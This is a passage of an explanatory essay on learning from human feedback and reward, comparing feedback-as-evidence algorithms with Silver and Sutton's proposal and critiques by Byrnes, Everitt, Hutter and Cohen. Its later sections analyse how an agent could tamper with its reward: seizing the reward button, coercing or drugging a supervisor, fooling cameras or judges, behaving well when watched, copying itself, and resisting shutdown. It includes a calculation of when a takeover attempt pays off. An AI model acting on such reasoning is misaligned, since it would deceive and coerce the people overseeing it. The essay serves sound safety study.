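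SABL describes a teacher with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. When she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺, and when she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻. So

P(silence | action correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | action wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

If a teacher misjudges one action in five, praises nine times in ten when she approves and scolds only one time in ten when she disapproves, she will stay silent after 26 per cent of correct actions and 74 per cent of incorrect ones. A single silence then lowers the probability that an action was correct from 50 to 26 per cent. Silence carries no information if she is equally likely to stay silent whether she approves or disapproves.

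The agent usually isn't told which kind of teacher it has. An extended version, I-SABL, infers this during training. Once explicit praise and scolding have shown the correct action in some situations, the algorithm can measure how often the teacher responded to right and wrong choices in those situations. It then uses those rates to interpret the teacher's silences elsewhere.

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats from a cornfield. Rats appeared at twelve points around the edge, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions. Two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward did so in 17 and 19 per cent. The researchers had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value, so SABL's advantage did not come from interpreting silence. In a second study, mostly with experienced dog trainers,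 I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent.

Unlike Advise, these algorithms were tested with real people. But the dog's choice had no effect on which rat came next, so reward loops could not arise. The studies show that an algorithm can learn faster by treating feedback as evidence, but not how much it gains in tasks where each action affects what happens next.

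### Praise that should fade

All these methods assume that the teacher judges an action the same way regardless of what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) dispute this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They found that people who watched a virtual dog take a mediocre route tended to praise its first step if the dog had previously behaved badly, and to punish the same step if the dog had behaved well. People would respond this way if they were judging how much better or worse the action was than the dog's usual behaviour.

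Suppose a dog can reach the house through the garden (worth 1), by a detour (worth 2) or by the path (worth 3). When the dog nearly always cuts through the garden, the detour has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 and deserves praise. Once the dog nearly always takes the path, the same detour has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves a scolding. The path's advantage starts at +2 and shrinks towards 0 as the dog adopts it. Praise for taking the path should fade as the dog learns, because each correct choice improves less on what the dog usually does.

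Their algorithm is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each action the algorithm changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where f is the teacher's feedback, α sets the size of the steps, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the action just taken. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the agent tries its favourite actions more often than the rest.

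In the standard version of this formula, a second part of the program, called the critic, estimates the advantage from rewards. In COACH, a human teacher takes the critic's place. If her feedback equals the advantage, the updates raise the expected return on average until no small change would raise it further. The algorithm therefore still maximises a return, but the teacher has already added up the rewards when she decides how pleased to be.

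She can't do this exactly, because an action's advantage depends on the agent's policy, which she can only estimate by watching the agent.

The algorithms can draw different conclusions from the same feedback. Suppose an owner praises a step onto the path three times and then says nothing the next two times. The percentages assume that one judgement in five is wrong, and SABL uses the figures for the teacher who rarely scolds.

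| Algorithm | After three words of praise | After two silences |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Predicts praise for this step | No change |
| Advise | 98.5% likely to be correct | No change |
| SABL | 98.5% likely to be correct | 89% likely to be correct |
| COACH | The step has become more probable | No change |

A well-trained dog should expect the silences if COACH's assumption holds, but under SABL they are a reason for doubt. Both readings are reasonable, and the right one depends on the owner. Fainter praise is also a problem for TAMER because it lowers the prediction for an action the trainer still wants, and MacGlashan and colleagues made a robot abandon a correct habit by rewarding the habit too weakly.

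A trainer used COACH to teach a small, camera-equipped wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it. Each took less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. In one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave a large reward that was credited to the whole approach. This is evidence that COACH can work on a real machine, but only weak evidence that it suits ordinary teachers, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately let praise fade in the way the algorithm is designed to handle.

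### Learning the reward before maximising it

TAMER and COACH depend on a teacher who can tell, step by step, what a good player would do. This is difficult when the agent is meant to play better than the teacher. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make this objection to feedback about values and advantages in general. Such feedback requires the person to work out which actions led to a good result, and they expect that agents trained this way will seldom go far beyond human performance.

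In reward modeling, people judge outcomes to train a reward model, and the agent works out how to achieve the good ones. A person who rejects a losing game of Tetris does not have to know which piece was badly placed. She also does not have to watch everything the agent does, which matters because such agents may need weeks of play. Separating the reward model from the agent also makes faults easier to find, since developers can check whether the reward model misrepresents people's judgments or the agent has failed to do what the model rewards.

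Leike and colleagues state that their proposal assumes a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They find the first assumption plausible because most humans learn what others want, and because machine learning has worked well on other concepts that nobody can define, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. The second assumption fails for some tasks. Checking a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, although people may find an explanation easier to check. For work that people can't evaluate unaided, Leike and colleagues suggest training simpler agents by the same method to help.

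Reward modelling first uses feedback as information, to train a model of what people want, and then uses the model's output as the agent's reward. The agent maximises that output even where it differs from what people want, so its safety depends on how well the model has learned. If the model mistakenly gives a little reward for each step towards the house and takes none away for turning back, the agent has the same reason to pace as the original dog.

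### The written reward as evidence

The agent could instead treat its reward as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the function is good evidence of what she wants in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) built a method on this idea, called inverse reward design. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) formulates the same logic so that it also covers spoken advice.

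Let w be the reward the designer really has in mind and r the one she writes. The method assumes that she tends to write formulas that lead to good behaviour in the setting she knows:

P(r | w) ∝ exp(β × U(r, w)).

Here U(r, w) is how well an agent that follows r would do in that setting, measured by w, and β is how reliably she picks the better formula. The agent then reasons backwards:

P(w | r) ∝ P(r | w) × P(w).

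Suppose the owner writes a reward formula for a robot that crosses her yard, and it gives 0 both for wading through a pond and for walking on grass. She may not mind the robot getting wet, or she may consider it a loss of 10. The robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of one half. For simplicity, assume that the only other formula she might have written gives −1 for wading, that β is 1, and that a robot with no preference wades half the time.

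If her yard has no pond, both formulas produce the same behaviour there, so her choice between them gives the robot no information about ponds. When the robot meets a pond in a neighbour's yard, it still assigns a 50% chance to wading causing a loss of 10. That is an expected loss of 5, so it goes round. A robot that took the formula she chose literally would rate wading and walking equally.

If her own yard has a pond, the same 0 is much stronger evidence that she doesn't mind a wet robot. An owner who minded would have expected to lose 5 on average with this formula and nothing with the other. She would have written the 0 with probability e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an owner who didn't mind. The chance that this owner minds therefore falls to about 1.3 per cent, and the expected loss from wading falls to about 0.13.

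An agent that treats feedback as information maximises its best estimate of the true reward rather than the feedback itself. It can base that estimate on any evidence, including evidence that isn't a number. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to ordinary remarks. The learner identifies how positive each remark is and which features of the task it concerns, then looks for weights on those features that would explain the tone. "Good job" counts in favour of whatever the learner has just done. The learner can also use a remark like "You should have gone to the living room", which favours something it didn't do, whereas an algorithm that accepts only a reward for the last action has no obvious use for it. With human teachers, the best of the paper's three artificial learners performed nearly as well as a human learner.

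### Asking what the person wants

In these methods the agent waits for evidence, but in an assistance game it can also seek evidence out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an agent share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both therefore benefit when the agent tries to find out and the person acts in ways that help it learn.

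Suppose a dog can't tell whether its owner wants it at the house or the gate. If the right place is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, guessing is worth 0 on average. If looking back at the owner takes one step and would settle the question, it is worth 0.9 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The dog therefore has a reason to look back only while it is uncertain.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, cites that work as a precedent for a more general theory. He is a philosopher and mainly wants to explain human and animal minds. Reward in the textbook does two jobs, he observes, since it is both the signal that updates the agent's estimates and the thing the agent tries to obtain. In living creatures the jobs seem to come apart. Simple signals, such as the taste of sugar, train us, yet most of us would not consider a life spent pressing a button for those signals a success.

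His formal version starts from a hidden quantity θ, which fixes how good each outcome really is for the agent. He calls this basic value. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, which may be a reward signal, with probability

P(o | s, a, s′, θ),

and it updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. To value a situation, it averages over the possible values of θ, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The textbook framework is then the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same thing. He compares reward to light on the retina, which informs us about distance without being what our sense of distance is about.

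It follows, in his view, that a rational agent of this kind would not manufacture reward signals, because it would be planting misleading evidence about its own goal. The dog and the biscuit tin show how this works. If the dog knows that opening the tin produces a biscuit whatever its owner wants, the biscuit is equally probable under every θ, and Bayes' rule leaves its beliefs where they were. It has learned nothing and gained nothing it was after. (The dog in this theory isn't hungry.)

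The argument depends on the dog knowing where the biscuit came from. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. A dog that takes every biscuit as a message from its owner can't do this. If it knocks the tin open by accident and gets a biscuit, it becomes more confident that she wants the tin open, so it will open the tin again, trying to help.

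He also shows that an agent can skip Bayes' rule and feed the signal into the ordinary learning update. Its estimates still converge on the right values in simple settings if the signal is correct on average about the basic value of each step. Opening the tin breaks that condition. Because the agent uses the same update as a textbook agent, the value it assigns to opening the tin will rise as the textbook agent's does. A theory of what the signal is about therefore protects the agent only if its learning algorithm can distinguish good evidence from bad.

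### The teacher in the model

Critics can object that this moves the difficulty without removing it. A designer no longer has to write a reward that is safe to maximise, but she has to describe the teacher. Advise needs C, SABL needs ε and two rates of silence, inverse reward design needs β and a list of formulas the designer might have written, and de Font-Reaulx's agent needs a probability for every signal under every θ. If the description is wrong, more feedback can make the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion.

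The voting formula shows how quickly this can happen. It treats errors as independent, but an owner who has misunderstood the task makes the same error every time. After she has labelled a wrong step "right" five times, an agent that sets C at 0.8 is 99.9 per cent sure that the step is correct. De Font-Reaulx accepts that his own theory has the same limit. If healthy eating is what matters and the signal is sugar, learning doesn't converge on the right values.

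Defenders can answer that maximising the feedback also requires a model of the teacher, and an implausible one. It assumes that her praise measures the quantity she wants more of, and that it makes sense to add up praise from different moments. The pacing dog shows what happens when she means something else. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that if an algorithm takes feedback as reward, the trainer has to make sure the feedback contains no loophole, which limits how she can teach. I think this answer works against anyone who would feed human praise into an ordinary maximiser, but not against someone who would leave human praise out altogether.

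Their other answer is that the agent can also learn about the teacher. I-SABL learns what a teacher means by silence. Sumers and colleagues study advice about mushrooms, in simulations where a speaker may be thinking only of the patch in view, for which "take that one" is useful, or of many future patches, for which "blue ones are poisonous" is useful. A listener that wrongly assumed the speaker was thinking far ahead read too much into her advice and did worse than one that took it literally. A listener that inferred both how far ahead she was thinking and what she valued drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that loss.

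This helps when the true teacher is among those the algorithm can model. I-SABL allows for any rates of silence, but it treats them as fixed for the whole session. It therefore can't model a teacher who praises freely at first and says less as the dog improves, as COACH's designers think she should. Someone could extend it to cover her and other kinds of teacher, but an algorithm that allows for every possible teacher can fit any record of feedback to almost any goal.

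Advise has a further safeguard, because its agent also learns from the game's score. Enough bad results can outweigh a teacher's mistaken feedback. TAMER and COACH learn only from the teacher, so they lack this safeguard. It is also unavailable in many of the tasks for which people want to use human feedback, because those tasks have no score.

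## The case for letting the environment supply the reward

Many tasks have no score, but people can usually measure something about the result. Someone who wants to get fitter can track their resting heart rate, and someone learning Spanish can take an exam. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that agents learn from measurements like these instead of from people's opinions of their actions. David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, to surpass people in many fields, and they think rewarding such agents according to human opinion would usually prevent this.

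### Reading the recipe and tasting the cake

Suppose an agent invents cake recipes. An expert can read each recipe and score it before anyone bakes the cake, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Or someone can eat the cake and report how it tasted. This is a grounded reward, one that measures the effect of the agent's action on the world.

Both signals come from a person, but they differ in what the person has seen before giving the reward. Silver and Sutton mention a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. The usual way of training an assistant relies on prejudgement, because a rater who prefers one piece of health advice to another hasn't seen what happens to anyone who follows it.

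Silver and Sutton object to prejudgement because it limits the agent to what the judge can recognise. Suppose the expert gives a familiar recipe 7 out of 10 and a strange one 4, while people who ate the cakes would give them 7 and 9. An agent trained on the expert's scores will drop the better recipe. Further training will make it better at earning high scores from her, but will never correct her mistake. TAMER and COACH, the algorithms that learn from a trainer's step-by-step feedback, rely on the trainer to foresee consequences, which Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

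Their best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Knox and Stone's Tetris results also support their case. The agents that people trained did far worse than those that learned from the game's own score for long enough.

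A proof checker and a Tetris score are exact, and the agent can't easily interfere with them, but heart rate is only a rough guide to health, and an exam tests only part of what it means to know Spanish. When the reward comes from actual consequences, the judge no longer has to predict them, but somebody still has to decide which measurements matter. Waiting for consequences can also slow learning. Mathewson notes that OpenAI's Dota 2 agent learned much more slowly when it was rewarded only for the result of the game.

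### How users choose what counts

Silver and Sutton cite an argument that maximising a single signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world. They accept that such an agent would be of little use to people with different goals, so they sketch a scheme in which users decide which measurements the agent should pursue.

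The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network serves as the reward function, turning the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into one number. For this goal, it might calculate the number from the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns by trial and error to raise this number. Occasionally the user reports how satisfied she is, and the reward function adjusts how much each measurement counts. The agent then learns from the new reward.

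For example, suppose the reward for each day is

reward = thousands of steps + w × hours of sleep,

where w is the weight on sleep. The agent can get the user to follow a hard routine, with 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, or a gentle one, with 9,000 steps and 8 hours. If w is 1, the hard routine earns 14 + 6 = 20 and the gentle one 9 + 8 = 17, so the agent chooses the hard one. The user reports that she is exhausted, and w rises to 3. The hard routine now earns 32 and the gentle one 33, so the agent switches. Her tracker supplies a reward every day, but she had to complain only once. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning in this way.

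They describe this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the agent searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the system searches for weights that produce behaviour the user likes. Singh and colleagues' experiment with food and water had the same structure, with the designer's measure of fitness in place of the user's satisfaction.

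Human approval therefore still determines the agent's ultimate goal, although people no longer score each action. Silver and Sutton even say in a footnote that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, and the reward from measurements as a means to it. Their proposal is closer to reward modelling than their criticism of human judgement suggests, because in both cases a network trained on people's reactions produces the reward. The main difference is that their network also takes in measured consequences, and the user gives feedback after experiencing the results.

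Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources making them. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward function before that happened, much as people revise the goals they set each other when they see somebody gaming the system. They don't promise that this will always work, and they acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

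### Why a better choice of measurements may not help

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning, agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably consist of agents like these. But he denies that Silver and Sutton have a workable way to steer them.

His argument starts with the measurements used to set the reward. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug her. Accurate measurements don't solve the problem, since the agent could threaten to kill her unless she exercised, and she would really take the steps. An agent with five years to improve her Spanish results could bribe the examiner, or steal money to pay for tutors.

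These examples assume that the agent has no scruples, and Byrnes argues that it would not acquire any just by dealing with people. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but this doesn't make her want to queue unless she already wants ice cream or wants to fit in. Most people have inborn drives to fit in and to care about others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would have such drives only if its reward function produced them, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write such a function. He partly exempts language models, because they acquire much of their behaviour directly from human writing. He therefore takes their apparent kindness as some evidence of how they will behave, but would not do the same for the agents Silver and Sutton describe.

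The user's feedback is supposed to catch these failures. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that reports of satisfaction and signs of distress are also measurements. An agent that gains from good reports can force the user to give them, or change her so that she gives them willingly.

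The fitness agent has similar reasons to interfere with the feedback that sets its weights. With w at 1, it receives a reward of 20 a day from the hard routine. If it judges the future by its present weights, a complaint that moves the user to the gentle routine will lower its daily reward by 3, so it has a reason to stop her from complaining. If it maximizes whatever reward it will actually receive, the same complaint raises its daily reward from 20 to 33, so it has a reason to provoke one. A designer could remove the incentive to provoke complaints by rescaling the reward. An agent that pursued the user's satisfaction directly would have no incentive to change w, but it would gain from anything that made her report more satisfaction.

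Byrnes therefore thinks the upper level doesn't help. He imagines a system that chooses weights for 100 different measurements. If every choice gives the agent a reason to do something terrible, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses. The claim that every choice would do this is the most demanding premise in his argument, and he supports it with examples rather than a proof. He invites anyone to write down a reward function for human well-being and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but he expects it to look very different from a weighted list of measurements.

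### When repairs stop working

Engineers already deal with badly chosen rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward and try again. For instance, when a boat in the racing game Coast Runners went in circles to collect points, they could move or remove the points. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable agents.

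He thinks it will fail when agents become good enough at planning in the real world. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off will plan around that, just as somebody who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. For example, it could behave well while the programmers are watching and copy itself to other computers. They might see nothing wrong until they could no longer stop it.

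Learning from experience has a related weakness. The agent chooses a plan using its current estimates of value, and the reward corrects those estimates only after the agent has carried out the plan. This is good enough for most mistakes, because the agent does better next time. But if the agent's mistake is to rewrite its own reward function or escape its programmers' control, the correction may come too late.

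Designers could reward the agent only for results within the next hour, which would give it less reason to plan a takeover. But Byrnes points out that this would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Silver and Sutton value strategies that human judges would fail to appreciate, whereas other DeepMind researchers, working on a training method called MONA, regard effective plans that people don't understand as a danger. An agent that can find a better treatment than any doctor would recommend may also be able to evade its supervisors in ways they wouldn't think of.

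### Answers to Byrnes

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter objected that ordinary human feedback would deal with his simpler examples. Early in training, an agent would be too weak to force anyone to praise it, and if it tried, negative feedback would teach it not to. Byrnes replied that a chess program could learn not to lose its queen and still discover queen sacrifices later. Similarly, he argued, an agent able to run a company would have explored well beyond its first lessons.

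The comparison has a weakness. A chess program can safely try a sacrifice in millions of games, whereas people may catch an agent that tries and fails to take over its feedback. Still, an agent that understands the world well enough might work out the consequences without trying it. The commenter was not optimistic either, and worried more that the agent would learn some other goal that fitted its training but led to strange behaviour in new situations.

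Another commenter argued that developers would have to solve much of the problem before they could build such capable agents. Programs like AlphaZero reached superhuman play in games where they had almost no way to cheat. In open-ended work, an agent that earns reward for plausible but worthless papers and broken code won't be able to automate research, so companies would have to find a general remedy, which might also make the agents safer.

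Byrnes thought a much simpler method could work, in which a person is given a reward button and told to press it only once she is sure the work has succeeded. If the task was to earn a billion dollars, she could wait until the money was in the bank and someone had checked how it got there. The agent would have to learn from rare rewards, an ability Byrnes expects researchers to develop. It could then become very capable even if no one had solved the underlying problem, and the method would work until the agent could seize the button.

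A reward given after checking the results is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, so Byrnes accepts much of their case about capability. He and the commenter agreed that it would be encouraging if an agent could seize the button and chose not to. They disagreed about whether people could safely reward agents for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend. The commenter thought checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes answered that long-running disagreements in the field show how easily people accept bad arguments about alignment.

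A third commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might say his sketch is incomplete but engineers will be able to improve it before agents can do irreversible harm. Byrnes replied that nobody can be sure the problem has a solution until somebody finds one.

### What the proponents did next

In January 2026, The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* that Silver had left to start Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the planned agent as having no pre-training and no imitation, and as learning in "a world built to teach it". Byrnes partly exempts language models because imitating human writing gives them a source of good behaviour, which this agent would lack. If people build the agent's world, they also have to decide what it rewards, as they did for Go.

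Silver's ambitions also go well beyond games. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he told WIRED that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics for itself. A new form of government would be harder to judge by its consequences than a cake, because those consequences might take decades to appear and be difficult to undo.

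Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, a company whose agents are also meant to learn from their own experience. But he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep revising what it has learned. That complexity is also a reason to doubt that good behaviour in a simulator would carry over to the real world.

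Sutton told a conference in September 2025 that certain organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, as the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports. His claim is about the motives of people who worry, and it doesn't answer Byrnes's argument. In December 2025, Byrnes still called Silver and Sutton's analysis of reward "cursory and flawed" in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

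*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives some evidence about the upper level of their scheme. It describes a search in which language models write reward functions and the system keeps improving them. Higher benchmark scores did not reliably mean that the agents behaved as the researchers intended. An AI judge also scored video clips in which the camera angle hid the results that mattered, until people noticed and had them remade. Human correction worked here, but the fault was in the camera angle and people could see it.

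Silver and Sutton's scheme depends on users being able to notice a bad result, report it honestly and have the reward changed. Byrnes accepts that people can do this with today's agents. The dispute is over whether they can still do it once an agent can foresee the correction and gain by preventing it, and whether the faults that matter will show up before then.

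## The case against basing very capable agents on external reward

Silver and Sutton would change what earns reward, but the reward would still come from outside the agent, for example from a fitness tracker, an examiner or a satisfied user. The strongest sceptics object to this arrangement whatever is measured. If an agent plans to collect as much reward as it can, and it has access to the source of the reward, it may get more by taking control of that source than by doing the work.

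### Earning reward and seizing it

The argument is simplest for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computable explanation of how its actions lead to rewards and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Its definition doesn't include what the reward is for. If threatening the person who controls the reward would bring the maximum reward forever, AIXI would rate the threat as highly as an honest way of earning the same amount.

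A real machine's environment includes the wiring that carries the reward and the person who decides how much to give. That person can try to make good work bring more reward than anything else the agent could do, but can keep this up only while the agent is unable to take control of the reward.

Suppose a robot's owner gives it a reward between 0 and 1 each day, and honest work earns 0.7 on average. The robot could instead spend 30 unrewarded days trying to seize the reward button. If it succeeds, it gets 1 a day from then on. If it fails, she switches it off and it gets nothing more. Honest work is worth 0.7/(1 − γ), and the attempt is worth pγ³⁰/(1 − γ), where p is the probability of success. The attempt is therefore the better plan when

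p × γ³⁰ > 0.7.

With γ at 0.9, the robot discounts the future so heavily that even certain success isn't worth the wait. With γ at 0.99, it needs about a 95 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, and with γ at 0.999, about 72 per cent. The danger grows as agents look further ahead and become more likely to succeed.

The owner could give higher rewards for honest work, since a robot that already gets 0.99 a day has little more to gain. But if she gives nearly the maximum whatever the robot does, it learns almost nothing about what she wants. It could also still gain by making sure she never stops rewarding it.

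### The person in the chain

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) consider the case where a person gives the reward by hand. The person observes something that happens in the world, judges it, and sends a reward. The designer wants the agent to influence only what happens in the world, but the agent may also be able to influence the person's observations, the person herself, and the reward signal.

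In the main example, a household robot's remote control works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends rewards through a secure, encrypted channel. The robot takes her vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever she gives less than the maximum reward, anybody comes too close, or its charging outlet loses power. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because the owner presses the button herself.

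Other hypothetical agents give the supervisor a drug that makes her approve of anything, or slip stories into her news feed about how much they have improved the world. In one real example, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it appeared to a person watching to be holding the object.

Everitt and Hutter conclude that for an agent that maximises the reward signal, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal, regardless of how the agent got those rewards. They think human reward of this kind creates more problems than it solves.

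Replacing the person with a written reward function gives the agent other ways to get reward without doing what people want. A program that looks after a computer system might notice that one variable in memory tracks its own reward. It could raise the variable, then encrypt the system so that nobody can lower it again. An agent could also leave the function alone and control its inputs. In a 2011 thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, an agent builds a "delusion box" around itself to gain complete control over its observations. If a human judge checked the results directly, the agent would no longer have a reason to fool its own sensors, but it would have a reason to fool the judge.

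### The box and the camera

These examples assume that the agent already cares about the signal rather than the result it stands for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to care about the signal through ordinary reasoning. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

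The argument starts with an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is always right, so nobody has to worry about mistaken judgements. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far fits two explanations equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which rules out the first explanation. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

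In an article for general readers that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would leave people no usable energy to live on. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Even if it is already almost certain of full reward for a million years, it would still use more energy to raise that probability slightly.

Each step of the argument needs a premise, and the first is that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines a series of unfamiliar video games with 50 attempts at each. To score well, a player has to guess early what each game rewards and then test the guess. The premise is plausible for agents that take on new kinds of work, though Cohen accepts that a program might do some narrow tasks without such reasoning. It is less clear for an agent that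 developers train and then release without a reward signal. Such an agent could hold up the paper, but it would receive no reward to show which hypothesis was right.

The agent must also recognise when a test is worth the reward it gives up. Suppose the agent gives up one full reward to run the test, and control of the camera would add 0.3 to the reward at every later step. Ignoring discounting, if the agent puts the odds that the camera matters at even, the test makes up the lost reward on average within seven steps. If it puts the odds at one in a million, this takes more than three million steps. Cohen expects normal progress to produce agents that reason this way, but he has designed one that does not, so he regards the premise as likely rather than certain.

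The calculation depends on how plausible the camera explanation is to start with, and Cohen gives a chess program as a clear exception. For that program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than an explanation involving planet Earth and a computer whose output somebody could change, so a rational program would never test the second. An agent that works in the wider world already has to understand cameras and computers, so including them makes the explanation only slightly more complex.

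His interviewers asked whether developers could teach the agent early on that numbers on paper don't count. They might occasionally cover the camera and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the agent could then conclude that its reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. Each correction makes the camera explanation a little more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough corrections could make an agent dismiss that explanation.

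The argument also assumes that the agent can run experiments without giving up much. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent will usually find such an experiment, although a chess program with about twenty moves available might not. But these experiments could also alert people, who may notice a sheet of paper in front of a camera. If agents start running them while they are still weak, their developers will have some warning.

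Finally, the agent must be able to take control and keep it against human opposition. Cohen thinks this is hard and would require taking over the world, because people would switch off an agent that tried anything less. One interviewer objected that an agent capable of defending the Earth against comets could more easily alter its own code. Cohen answered that maximizing its reward for a moment would not be enough, because people could shut it down the next day. The interviewer still thought the agent might try altering its code first.

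The argument is therefore conditional, and much of it concerns how powerful agents will become, which a thought experiment cannot settle. It also assumes that the agent chooses actions in order to get reward. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, denies that training generally produces such agents. Cohen and Hutter ask researchers to design agents that do not meet its premises, and suggest that governments might ban agents that combine long-term planning with extensive computation in environments that include people. Such a ban would cover much of what Silver and Sutton hope to build.

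### When some of the rewards are false

An agent might avoid the problem if its goal were not the signal itself. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that agents should learn values instead of maximising reward. The agents described earlier that treat reward as evidence follow a similar idea. Such an agent has no reason to pursue a reward it knows to be false, but it has to find out which rewards are false.

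Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examine how hard that is. In their model, every situation s has a true reward, Ṙ(s), which the agent never sees directly. The agent sees an observed reward,

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where Cₛ describes how that situation distorts the signal. For instance, a cleaning robot steps into the shower, the water short-circuits its sensor, and it reads 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than one that knew the truth from the start.

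By their first theorem, if any true reward and any distortion are possible, then whatever method an agent uses, its worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret any agent could suffer. For example, suppose a robot can either shower, where it reads a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it reads 0. In one world, both readings are right. In another, the shower is truly worth 0 and cakes are worth 1, but both readings are reversed. The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction x of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − x per step in the first world and x in the second. Its worst-case loss is smallest when it splits its time evenly, and it then loses half a point per step in either world.

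The general proof uses the same trick, pairing each world with one in which every true reward is 1 minus the original. The distortion makes the observed rewards the same in both, so an agent loses in one world whatever true reward it gains in the other.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since if any distortion is possible, the agent can learn nothing about the true reward from the observed one. The theorem means that designers have to assume something about how rewards go wrong, but it does not establish how much. Their next result is more troubling, because it shows that some natural assumptions are not enough. These assumptions are that the agent can move freely between situations and stay in any of them, that many situations are good, and that only a few readings are false.

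Suppose there are ten situations with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent tries them all and settles in the one with an observed reward of 1. In another world with the same observed rewards, that situation's true reward is 0.1, and the situation with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two of the observed rewards are false in that world, but the agent loses 0.9 at every step forever. With a thousand situations, the loss per step can reach 0.999.

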